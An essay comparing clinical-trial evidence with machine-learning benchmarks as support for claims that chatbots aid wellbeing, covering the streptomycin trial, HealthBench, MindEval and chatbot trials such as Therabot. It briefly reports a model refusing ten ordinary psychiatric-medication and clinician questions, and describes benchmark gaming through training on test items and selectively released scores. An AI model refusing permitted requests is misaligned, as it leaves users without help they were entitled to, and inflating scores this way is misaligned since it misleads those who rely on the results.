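# Clinical evidence standards and machine-learning benchmarks as proof that an AI model is good for its users

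## The two standards and the claims they are asked to support

Researchers have two established ways of showing that a product does what its makers say. In medicine and psychology, they give it to people and compare what happens to them with what happens to similar people who went without. In machine learning, which builds systems that learn from data, they give the system a fixed set of problems and score its answers, which measures its output rather than its effect on people. For decades, researchers rarely had reason to use both methods on the same product, because a pill has no output to score and nobody expected a program that reads handwriting to improve its users' mood. Chatbots now give them a reason to use both. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to write more of it, and its makers test it as they would any other machine-learning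 system. Some of them now also tell the public that it supports wellbeing, which is a claim about its effect on people.

### How medicine came to demand trials

A clinical trial is a planned experiment on patients, and *The Internet and Clinical Trials* describes comparison as its essence. Some patients get the treatment, while the control group gets a comparator, which may be nothing yet (a waitlist), usual care, or another active product. Researchers judge the treatment by measuring an outcome called the endpoint. They may measure several, but they name one in advance as the primary endpoint, because if they measured twenty and chose afterwards, they would have a good chance of finding one that improved by luck. In a randomised controlled trial, chance decides who goes into which group. Doctors left to choose tend to give a new drug to their healthier patients, which makes the drug look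 more effective than it is. Random assignment tends to even out that difference, along with others that nobody has thought of.

The best-known early example is British. After the Second World War the UK's Medical Research Council had a small supply of streptomycin, a new antibiotic, to test against tuberculosis. Crofton (2004), in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*, recalled the work from the inside, having coordinated one hospital's share of it as a young doctor. Some forms of the disease needed no control group. Tuberculous meningitis had killed almost everyone who caught it, so any recovery counted in the drug's favour. But patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often got better anyway, even from very advanced disease, and a recovery after streptomycin therefore proved little. (Low mood and loneliness resemble lung tuberculosis in this respect: they often lift without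 help.)

The statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that, because streptomycin was so scarce, it would be unethical not to measure its advantage over bed rest, the standard treatment. Each hospital had a set of numbered envelopes containing cards marked S for streptomycin or C for control, in an order set by random numbers. When the organisers accepted a patient, they opened the next envelope. Three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug. After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died, against 14 of the 52 on bed rest. Crofton's account gives 15 deaths on bed rest, but Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, put the ratio of the two death rates at 3.70, which is correct only if there were 14.

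The results depended heavily on how long the doctors followed the patients. In the following six months, by Crofton's count, another 8 patients died in the streptomycin group and another 9 in the control group. The bacteria had become resistant. Junod, in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a history of trials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), credits Hill with showing conclusively that streptomycin could cure tuberculosis. Crofton, who saw patients improve and then deteriorate, wrote more accurately that nobody could rely on the drug alone to do so. The trial's lasting contribution was its method. The Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) became a landmark largely because it described in detail how the team had kept anyone from knowing in advance which treatment the next patient would get.

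Drug companies were slow to copy it. In the 1930s, as Junod recounts, the FDA had taken the maker of Banbar to court. Some diabetics were taking Banbar, a "cure" made of milk sugar and horsetail, instead of insulin. The maker produced letters from grateful customers. Government officials matched some of the letters with death certificates showing that the writers had died of diabetes, but the government still lost because the law required proof that the maker intended to defraud. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a drug was safe, but not that it worked. William Goodrich, later the FDA's chief counsel, remembered the typical evidence of those years as a letter from a doctor who had received free samples: "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

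Thalidomide ended that arrangement. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had prescribed it as a sedative, including to pregnant women with morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with shortened or missing limbs. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, had refused to approve the drug because the company's safety data were insufficient and more anecdotal than clinical. In October 1962 Congress unanimously passed amendments that required companies to prove a drug's effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled" studies before selling it, and to report serious side effects afterwards. The disaster was about safety, but it led to a rule about effectiveness because the Senate had been holding hearings on the drug industry for several years and already had a bill ready.

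The wording of the 1962 law is relevant to chatbots because it tied what a company had to prove to what the company claimed. A company had to show that its drug would have "the effect it purports or is represented to have", but not that the drug was better than its rivals. Congress did not define "adequate and well-controlled" studies, though witnesses had made clear that the phrase meant at least a control group, random allocation and a standard way of judging results. In 1970 the FDA defined the phrase in regulations, which ruled out uncontrolled studies as evidence of effectiveness and generally called for two positive studies. Controls did not have to be placebos, and the agency accepted historical comparisons in some cases.

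### How machine learning came to rely on benchmarks

A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like, and the models then compete on the test set.

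Machine-learning benchmarks began around 1960, when several American laboratories were building programs to read handwriting and each laboratory judged its own. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards for everyone to use. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6% on the shared cards. Highleyman offered copies for the cost of reproduction and postage, and warned that the set was incomplete and should serve only as a temporary standard.

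Government funding made the practice widespread. During the 1960s the US defence research agency, now called DARPA, gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. The results were disappointing, and the funding dried up in the 1970s. Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, revived it in the mid-1980s with what became known as the common task framework: a precisely defined task, shared data, and a score calculated by a neutral body, the government's standards institute. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) doubt that any other sort of programme could have won American funding at the time. Researchers complained, and one compared it to "being in first grade again", but sponsors no longer had to rely on engineers' own claims about their work. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in language technology papers in the early 1990s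 but had become normal ten years later.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, continued this practice into the present era. In its best-known competition, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, including individual dog breeds. ImageNet was central to the advances in image recognition in the 2010s, when neural networks with many layers overtook older techniques. By then, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes, benchmarks had grown from a tool for funding decisions into the dominant method of evaluation in machine learning, and researchers took a new technique seriously only if it beat the best existing score.

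Benchmarks are a real scientific achievement, but a narrower one than leaderboards suggest. According to the Max Planck essay, when researchers tested ImageNet-era models on other sets of images, the order of the models stayed much the same but their scores changed. Such a benchmark was good for identifying the better of two models but poor for predicting how well either would do elsewhere. The essay adds that rankings are no longer stable in the era of language models, where scores combine many different tasks and adding a few weak models to the list can change the order at the top.

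A leaderboard can also be accurate but irrelevant. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team met this target in 2009 by combining 104 algorithms, but Netflix never used the winning system because it judged that the gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work. Customers had also begun to stream films by then, and Netflix could see what they watched, so their ratings mattered much less.

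### Why wellbeing brings the two together

More than a billion people now use AI, and many talk to chatbots about loneliness, grief or anxiety, often using products that were never meant for this. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, 2025) cites a count of about three million general-purpose chatbots that would act as mental health advisers if prompted. One Character.AI character described itself as a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999, above a small notice to treat everything it said as fiction.

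In many countries, the evidence a chatbot's maker must provide depends on whether it sells the chatbot as a treatment, and most companies in this market do not. A product that claims to treat depression counts as a medical device, so its maker must give the regulator evidence that it is safe and effective, but the maker of a product that offers support, coaching or company usually does not have to. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that general-purpose and wellness chatbots are often not classed as medical devices in the United States, even where people use them in ways that closely resemble clinical care. Their makers can therefore choose their own evidence, and a technology company will naturally choose the kind it already produces, which is benchmark results. Some benchmarks, such as MentalHealthBench, are now made for this purpose.

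Experts disagree about whether that is good enough. Parks and five co-authors, all of whom worked for a company with its own mental health chatbot, argue that makers have an ethical duty to show that their products are safe and their advice is sound. Nearly all the criteria they propose describe the chatbot's replies, such as whether they follow the scientific literature or show good conversational technique. A chatbot could meet every criterion without anyone having checked how its users were doing. In the Academy's volume, the psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman objects to evaluating AI systems by "AI, not clinical, standards" and wants them held to the measures that apply to drugs and psychotherapies. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team ran the randomised trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, considers such trials the most appropriate test of both safety and benefit for tools with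 a clinical purpose. Daniel Barron, another contributor, thinks it makes no sense to regulate AI as one thing. The evidence should fit the job and the harm that failure would do, so a chatbot that books appointments needs only a check that patients get their appointments.

Barron's position seems the most workable of these, but it depends on somebody saying what the job is. "Supporting wellbeing" does not say.

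Psychology is a precedent because it has long sat between the two standards. Its researchers run randomised trials of talking therapies and measure the results with validated instruments, meaning questionnaires or rating scales whose reliability and meaning they have tested in the population concerned. Yet no regulator approves a talking therapy before a therapist offers it. The evidence builds up through journals, professional guidelines and the decisions of those who pay for care. So trials may be the right test even where the law does not require them, and it is a weak objection for a chatbot company to say that its product is not a drug. But a client who receives a new or poorly tested therapy still has some protection from the therapist's training and from the profession's power to discipline its members, neither of which protects a chatbot's user.

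### Three kinds of claim

Much of the argument over standards comes from treating different claims as one. A company that talks about wellbeing may be making a behaviour claim, an effect claim or a rare-harm claim. The invented sentences below give an example of each.

A behaviour claim is a claim about what the model says, such as "When a user mentions suicide, our model gives the number of a crisis line." One can check it without any users by sending the model many suitable messages and reading the replies. Benchmarks were made to test such claims. The test messages may not resemble what distressed people write, but the model's output is still the right thing to examine.

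A company that says "People who talk to our model every day for a month become less lonely" is claiming an effect on people. The model's replies can't establish that effect, however many there are or however warm and well-judged they are. Somebody has to measure loneliness in users and in comparable people who did not use the model. Without the second group, even a large study has the same flaw as a doctor's letter about eight patients who did well, because neither shows whether people would have done as well anyway.

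A rare-harm claim says that serious harm is absent or below some rate, for example that fewer than one user in a million comes to serious harm through a model. Ordinary trials are too small to test such a claim. If a chatbot pushed one user in 100,000 into a crisis, a trial of 500 people would most likely see no cases, even though there would be 10,000 among a billion users. Evidence has to come from very large numbers of people, on the scale of the figures about users in distress that OpenAI published in October 2025, and from a system that notices harm when it happens. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, writes in the Academy's volume that her company's chatbot engaged with more than 1.5 million people and that no serious adverse events were detected. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during or after an intervention, whether or not the intervention caused it. Woebot had an unusually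 thorough safety system for a company of its kind, with an outside physician chairing its safety committee. But among 1.5 million people, some must have fallen seriously ill or died for unrelated reasons while using the product, and those would count as adverse events too. The total of zero therefore depends on which events the company learned about as well as on what happened to its users.

None of the three claims implies another. A model could give the crisis number every time and leave its users as lonely as before. It could also make most users somewhat happier while seriously harming a few, and the average would not show that harm.

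People can understand the claim "our model supports your wellbeing" in different ways. An engineer who worked on the model may mean that it answers distressed users in the way clinicians advised, and may have good benchmark results to prove it. A lonely person deciding whether to subscribe will probably take the claim as a promise that they will feel better. The parents of a troubled sixteen-year-old are likely to read it as an assurance that the model is safe. The company can have solid evidence for what the engineer meant but none for what the other readers understood, and those readers can't tell this from the claim itself.

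## How a benchmark turns conversations into a score

AI companies often quote a score on HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in May 2025, as evidence of how well their models answer health questions. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen et al., 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all cite it in the documents they publish about new models. The score is one number between 0 and 1. Producing it takes thousands of conversations, tens of thousands of marking criteria and a language model to do the marking, and OpenAI's choices at each stage affect what the score means.

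### Conversations and criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, language models generated some of the 5,000 conversations and others came from people deliberately trying to make models fail. OpenAI then selected conversations for their difficulty, so a model may do better on ordinary health questions than its score suggests, and a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that it handles 60% of them well.

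Each conversation ends with a message from the user. The tested model has to write the best reply it can to that message, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The model writes only one reply per conversation, so the test doesn't show how the user would have responded.

In September 2026 OpenAI released a second benchmark, MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped to develop. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), the company created it because most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and marked replies against broad criteria fixed in advance, while people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or a friend in trouble. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically written Chinese news item, reports that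 the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria. The invented users include teenagers, adults and carers, and their situations range from mild to urgent. According to the same item, OpenAI warns that the benchmark is no substitute for professional care.

Those figures work out at just over four criteria per conversation, against about eleven in HealthBench. (Fierce Healthcare counts 48,562 unique criteria in HealthBench, while HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* (2025) gives more than 57,000, probably because some criteria apply to several conversations.)

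A rubric is the list of weighted criteria used to mark a reply. Writing thousands of rubrics by hand is slow, so benchmark developers have begun to let a language model write the first draft. The risk is that the rubric will reflect a model's idea of a good reply, even though a clinician has approved it. *DistressBench* (2026), a benchmark of support for people in crisis, reports in unusual detail how much its clinicians changed. They kept only 531 of the 4,613 model-drafted criteria word for word, reworded the rest, and added 1,731 of their own. Each criterion had to describe a single behaviour that a marker could judge with a yes or a no, and the clinicians weighted it from 1 to 20 by its importance in that particular conversation. The amount of rewriting suggests that the clinicians did more than approve the draft, although people who edit a text tend to keep some of its assumptions.

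### Marking a reply

In HealthBench, a criterion can carry anything from 10 points down to minus 10. Positive points reward something a good reply should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. The score for one reply is

score = (sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets) / (sum of all the positive points in the rubric)

Negative points count only in the numerator, so a reply that earns every positive point and no negative ones scores 1, and a bad enough reply scores below zero.

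An invented case shows how the sum works. A woman writes that she has a five-week-old baby and cries every day, and that last night she thought her family would be better off without her. She asks if this is normal. The model answers kindly and in plain words. It explains that daily crying after a birth can be a sign of postnatal depression, which doctors can treat, and suggests that she ring her doctor in the morning. Then it adds that most new mothers feel like this and that it passes by itself.

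| Criterion | Points available | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she is thinking about suicide | 10 | No | 0 |
| Gives a way to reach urgent help | 8 | No | 0 |
| Explains that this may be postnatal depression and that doctors can treat it | 6 | Yes | 6 |
| Encourages her to contact a doctor or midwife | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses warm, plain language | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Suggests that the feelings will pass without help | −8 | Yes | −8 |

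The positive points add up to 30 and the reply earns 4, so it scores 0.13. Without its last sentence it would have scored 12 out of 30, or 0.40, and adding a crisis number to that version would have raised the score to 0.67. Many people would find the original reply considerate. It scores badly because the weights reflect the clinical judgement of the rubric's author, who made asking about suicide worth five times as much as a warm tone. If that question had been worth 2 points instead of 10, the version without the last sentence would have scored 0.55 rather than 0.40.

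A language model, called an automated judge, marks the replies of the model being tested. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and answers yes or no to whether the reply meets that criterion. Flathers and his colleagues used three automated judges to mark 20 models on 610 conversations, which means around 400,000 verdicts at HealthBench's usual number of criteria. Clinicians may disagree with an automated judge's verdicts, as they do with one another's, but no panel of clinicians could mark on this scale.

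A model's overall score is the mean of its scores on all the conversations, or zero if that mean is negative. That is why GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model several years old, has a score of 0.000 with no margin of error on the hardest mental health conversations in HealthBench.

The mean can hide a dangerous reply, which is what matters most to a distressed user. Suppose one model scores 0.6 on each of ten conversations, while another scores 0.7 on nine of them and −0.3 on the tenth, where it gives dangerous advice. Both have a mean of 0.6. Anyone who opened the benchmark's files would see the dangerous reply, but companies usually announce only the mean.

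Results on rare topics disappear into the overall score in the same way. HealthBench's conversations are not labeled by medical specialty, so a company with a strong overall score could not easily find out how its model did on mental health. To make this possible, Flathers and colleagues, a team of psychiatrists and researchers in Boston, had a language model screen all 5,000 conversations for those about mental health. Three clinicians then reviewed the candidates without seeing the model's verdicts. To check the screening, the team also included 150 conversations that the model had rejected. The clinicians judged 9 of those relevant, so the team searched the rejected conversations again and found some more.

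The final set has 610 conversations. The largest group, with 112 conversations, is about mental health around pregnancy and birth, and only 19 conversations have suicide or self-harm as their main subject. If a model that normally scores 0.6 got zero on all 19, its HealthBench score would fall by about 0.002. Most companies round their scores to two decimal places, so the drop would often not show.

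### A patient played by a model

Scoring one reply leaves out most of a user's conversation with a chatbot about a problem. A model can answer the first message well and still give in by the fifteenth, when the user has rejected all its suggestions and wants it to agree that things are hopeless. Some benchmarks therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays a person in a test conversation.

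*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. Most of the team worked at Sword Health, a digital health company, and clinical psychologists helped design every part of the test. To create a patient profile, a program first picks attributes such as age, personality and living situation from a large pool, with rules to prevent impossible combinations (a single person can't live with a spouse). A language model then turns the attributes into a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the reason for seeking help. Without the life story, the simulated patients kept repeating the same few generic pasts. The team made 50 patients, about half of them with severe depression or anxiety.

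Another language model receives the profile and instructions to play that patient and write as people do. It talks with the tested model for many turns. An automated judge then reads the whole conversation and scores it from 1 to 6 on each of five scales: clinical competence, ethical conduct, how well the model understood and adapted to the patient, the working relationship between them, and faults typical of AI, such as long-winded or unnatural writing. The final score is the mean of the five scales over all conversations. The judge gives overall marks instead of using a checklist because a good working relationship shows over an hour and may not be visible in any single reply.

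All 12 models in the study, which were among the best available in late 2025, averaged below 4 out of 6. They did particularly badly on the faults typical of AI. Scores were lower when the patient had severe symptoms and when the conversation was longer, and larger models were not reliably better. The drop in long conversations is the most useful of these findings because a test of single replies could not have revealed it.

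It is harder to tell whether the simulated patients resemble real ones. Pombal's team hired ten psychologists to play patients from the same profiles as the model, then scored how similar the two sets of messages were. The model came closest to the psychologists when it had the full instructions. With no instructions on style, it wrote messages almost ten times as long as theirs. But psychologists acting as patients may be more articulate and cooperative than people who are actually depressed.

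MindEval also gives the tested model information that it would lack in ordinary use. Sword Health explains that the model is told its role and given a summary of the patient's circumstances and clinical condition. A person who opens a general-purpose chatbot supplies neither, so the chatbot has to infer that the conversation is about mental health. MindEval is therefore a better test of a model set up as a therapist than of a general-purpose chatbot that people happen to use for therapy.

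### Why researchers trust the ranking

The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), called the common task framework the "secret sauce" of machine learning. He stresses that under DARPA's method, the referee scores entries on data that competitors have never seen. Researchers therefore don't have to prove why a method should work. They can try an idea and publish it if the score improves, and others can build on it immediately. Many small improvements of this kind have added up to large ones.

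Orr and Kang aptly compare benchmarking to sport, where competitors agree on the rules beforehand and so accept the result even when they agree on little else. Whoever tops a public table also gains prestige, customers and investors, so companies have a strong reason to improve whatever the table measures. If it measures how models treat people in distress, companies will put some effort into making their models treat those people better.

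HealthBench differs from Donoho's description because OpenAI has published both the conversations and the rubrics, so no data is hidden, and because OpenAI competes on the test it designed. Other mental health benchmarks also involve interested parties. MindEval comes from Sword Health, and *K-Bench* (2026), a test of high-risk conversations, received part of its funding from Kivira Health, with which some of its authors are affiliated. This doesn't prove bias. When the Boston team ran its own comparison on OpenAI's conversations and criteria, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI scored highest, even though OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the judge.

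That independent check was possible because benchmarks are easy to repeat. Before comparing any models, the team ran GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations to see whether its system matched OpenAI's. The model scored 0.157, compared with OpenAI's published score of 0.16. Clinical researchers can rarely reproduce each other's results so closely, partly because a patient can receive a treatment for the first time only once. The team also released every model's replies, so others can mark them again with a different judge.

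Benchmarks also make it easy to compare products. All 20 models received the same messages, so no model had an easier set of users. A trial that compared 20 chatbots on people would need an enormous number of participants. Benchmark testing also puts nobody at risk. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of commercial models. It would have been unethical to run that experiment with suicidal people, especially with models that might have encouraged suicide.

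### Leaks, practice and selective entry

Developers train language models on text from the internet, where benchmarks are also published, so a model may have been trained on the test items, like a student who has seen the exam in advance. Developers try to filter out such text, but copies and discussions of it spread. The problem could be worse than usual with a benchmark like HealthBench, because its published files contain the rubrics as well as the conversations, and a model trained on them could learn what earns points.

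MindEval partly guards against this by storing patient profiles instead of finished conversations. It generates new conversations for every model it tests, so there is no fixed conversation to memorise. However, the profiles and marking instructions are public, so a developer could repeatedly train a model on conversations with the same 50 simulated patients.

Practice is a harder problem than leaking because it need not involve cheating. Developers know what kinds of question the popular tests contain, and they increasingly train their models on similar material. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gave older and newer models the same extra practice on the kind of task in the test. Much of the newer models' apparent advantage then disappeared,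 which suggests that they had been better prepared for the test rather than generally more able.

If a mental health benchmark's criteria describe good care, a model trained to meet them should give better care, at least in conversations like those in the test. But its score is then a poor guide to how it handles other conversations. For example, a model that has learned to give a crisis number whenever the word "suicide" appears will do well on criteria about crisis numbers, but it may still miss a suicidal user who never uses the word.

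Companies can also improve a published score by choosing which results to release. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, receive replies from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard that companies often quote in their announcements. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Each version's rating depends partly on luck, so the highest-rated of the 27 will tend to look better than it is, even if all are equally good.

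Medical researchers name a primary endpoint in advance to prevent this problem. HealthBench scores are even more prone to it than public leaderboards, because the developer runs the test on its own computers, as many times and on as many model versions as it likes, and doesn't have to report the runs that went badly.

### Gaps too small to rank

A table of scores always ranks some models above others, even when the models are equally good. Flathers and colleagues worked out how much of their ranking reflected real differences between the models. The table below gives the scores and 95% intervals for the five leading models and a few others.

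| Model | Score on 610 conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.606–0.647 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.605–0.643 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.598–0.641 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.612 | 0.589–0.634 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 | 0.589–0.629 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.591 | 0.569–0.613 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.568 | 0.545–0.591 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.149–0.201 |

The intervals come from a method called the bootstrap. A computer draws 610 conversations at random from the 610 in the set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the score. It does this 1,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. The interval indicates roughly how much a score depends on which conversations happened to be in the test.

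Two models' scores can differ by more than chance even when their intervals overlap. Because all the models answered the same conversations, one can compare two models on each conversation and average the differences. This makes the comparison more precise because it removes the variation that comes from some conversations being harder for every model. The intervals for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 overlap, but their scores differ by 0.029, which is clearly more than chance would explain.

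Even this sharper method found only two differences among the ten possible pairs of top-five models. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 each scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol by slightly more than chance would usually produce. But if the ten comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 40%. After the standard correction for multiple comparisons, neither difference was statistically significant. The five models are statistically tied, so these data would not support an advertisement that called any of them the best for mental health.

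Selective reporting could also raise a model's score. By a rough calculation, a company that ran this test on 27 equally good versions of a model and published only the highest score would gain about 0.01 by luck, which is more than half the gap between first and fifth place.

Decisions about marking can matter as much. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer 10 of the 610 conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from clinicians about their patients. The team marked the empty replies like any others, and they scored around zero or below. Without those conversations, the model would have scored 0.631, higher than the leader. Marking refusals seems right to me because it reflects what users would have received, but a reader who sees only the ranking would not know that the order depended on it. The choice of judge changes the scores even more. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave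 scores about 0.12 higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, a difference seven times the gap between first and fifth, although all three judges put the models in nearly the same order. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same conversations.

Larger gaps are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored clearly below every other model in the table. More surprisingly, the newest model in each of three product lines scored below its predecessor: Claude Fable 5 below Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 below Kimi K2.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol below GPT-5.5. The last gap is marginal, but the other two are clear. Flathers and his colleagues conclude that mental health conversations do not automatically improve as models become more capable. They may be right, but newer models may instead write in a style that earns fewer points under criteria from 2025. The scores alone are not enough to tell which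 explanation is right.

Combining several benchmarks into one ranking raises the problem of weights again, on a larger scale. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues) takes 809 measures of model behaviour from 26 benchmarks and tests ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The order of the models changed with the benchmark, the user's age group and the weight given to each measure. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for how often they did something helpful, but 38.6 points for how often they avoided doing something harmful. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager would learn more from the harm figures than from any combined rank.

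## How a clinical trial turns participants into an estimate of effect

Like a benchmark, a clinical trial produces a number with an interval around it. The number is a difference between groups of people, so its meaning depends on whom the researchers recruited, what they gave the comparison group and how many people were still answering at the end. Heinz and colleagues' trial of Therabot, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, illustrates most of the steps. Therabot is a generative chatbot, meaning a language model composes its replies instead of choosing them from a script.

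The researchers recruited 210 adults through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, according to CTBH, the Dartmouth College research centre where they work. All had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned about half to the Therabot group and the rest to a waitlist. For four weeks, the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts. The team measured symptoms in both groups at four and eight weeks.

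### What researchers settle in advance

Before recruiting anyone, researchers are expected to register the trial by filing a public record of whom they will recruit, what each group will get and which main outcome they will measure. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a trial, registered in June 2024, that recruited 540 people to test an app offering CBT, a talking therapy that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. A registered trial, unlike a discarded benchmark run, stays on record even if nobody publishes the results, and readers can check whether the outcome in the paper is the one the researchers named beforehand.

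The plan also includes criteria for who may take part. To join the CBT trial, people had to score at least 7 out of 21 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, or at least 9 out of 27 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Higher scores mean worse symptoms. A threshold like this ensures that participants have symptoms that could improve.

Other trials accept almost anyone. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy app called ChatMind with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. They accepted any adult native speaker of English who had never used ChatMind and was not in psychiatric treatment. Excluding psychiatric patients protected them from a little-tested product, but it also means we can't learn from the trial how ChatMind affects such patients, who may well try a similar app on their own.

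Researchers then work out how many people they need. Kuta's team calculated that 16 people per group would give at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.24 standard deviations, and aimed for at least 26 to allow for dropouts. But according to figures the team cites, psychotherapies for depression typically achieve differences of between 0.11 and 0.61. A trial needs roughly 100 people per group for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.4, and about 400 for a difference of 0.2. The study had 147 people in three groups. The team described it as a pilot and said detecting smaller effects was not the priority.

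Random assignment comes last, and a computer now usually does it instead of the envelopes used in the streptomycin trial. Small groups can still differ by chance. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers* (Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and babies, with 15 women assigned to the chatbot and 15 to a book club that sent them a children's book every month. Eight women in the chatbot group were pregnant, compared with three in the book club, and the book club's median age was almost six years higher.

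### From questionnaires to an effect size

*Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that by the fourth week of the Therabot trial, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points on the waitlist. By the eighth week, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22 points. Therabot's estimated effect is the difference between the groups, which was 3.50 points at four weeks and 3.71 at eight. Treating the full 7.93-point fall as the effect would more than double the estimate. The waitlist comparison is needed because people tend to answer an advertisement about depression when they feel particularly bad, and many feel better two months later whatever they do.

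Even in a trial with a control group, readers can mistake a change within the treatment group for the effect of the treatment. In the Spanish-language pilot of Rosie, anxiety fell by a statistically significant 2.00 points among the women with the chatbot (P = .02) and by a nonsignificant 1.46 points in the book club (P = .11). The two falls differed by only 0.54 points, and a gap at least that large would arise about 65% of the time if the chatbot were no better than the books. The separate tests therefore don't show that the chatbot worked and the books did not. Norell and colleagues report the changes within each group and the difference between them, and they warn readers not to make too much of the fall within the chatbot group.

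To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers convert points into standard deviations. One common effect size, Cohen's d, is

d = (difference between the groups' average changes) / (standard deviation of the scores)

In Kuta's trial, ChatMind users improved by 2.67 points more on the PHQ-9 than people with no chatbot. Dividing that difference by the standard deviation of starting scores, about 5.7, gives an effect size (d) of 0.47. The effect size therefore depends partly on how much participants vary. With a standard deviation of 4, the same 2.67 points would have given a d of 0.67. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Heinz's team reported values of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating-disorder symptoms, which are large effects for any treatment of these conditions.

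Each estimate needs a confidence interval, which gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For ChatMind the 95% interval ran from 0.11 to 0.84, so the app's effect on depression might have been negligible or as large as Therabot's.

That result was also only narrowly significant. Because Kuta and colleagues had predicted that ChatMind would do better, they used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the P value. After correction for their eight planned comparisons, P was .046, under the usual limit of .05. A two-sided test with the same correction would have given about .09. They had registered the one-sided predictions beforehand, so they did not choose the test to suit the result. Still, a finding that depends on this choice needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

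Dropout during a trial makes the effect harder to estimate. In Kuta's trial, only 17 of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind completed all nine sessions. If researchers counted only those 17, they would be comparing the app's keenest users with everyone in the control group, and would lose the benefit of random assignment. The usual remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps all participants in their randomly assigned groups, whether or not they used the product. By this method, ChatMind did slightly better than ChatGPT on depression, but ChatGPT did slightly better among people who had completed the programme. Both differences were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

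Intention-to-treat analysis cannot recover answers that participants never gave. Kuta and colleagues write that 92 of their 147 participants filled in the final questionnaire, but their participant table lists only 71 who had not dropped out. By either count, more than a third of the final answers are missing. People with a favourable attitude to AI were also more likely to stay until the end, so they are overrepresented in the remaining answers.

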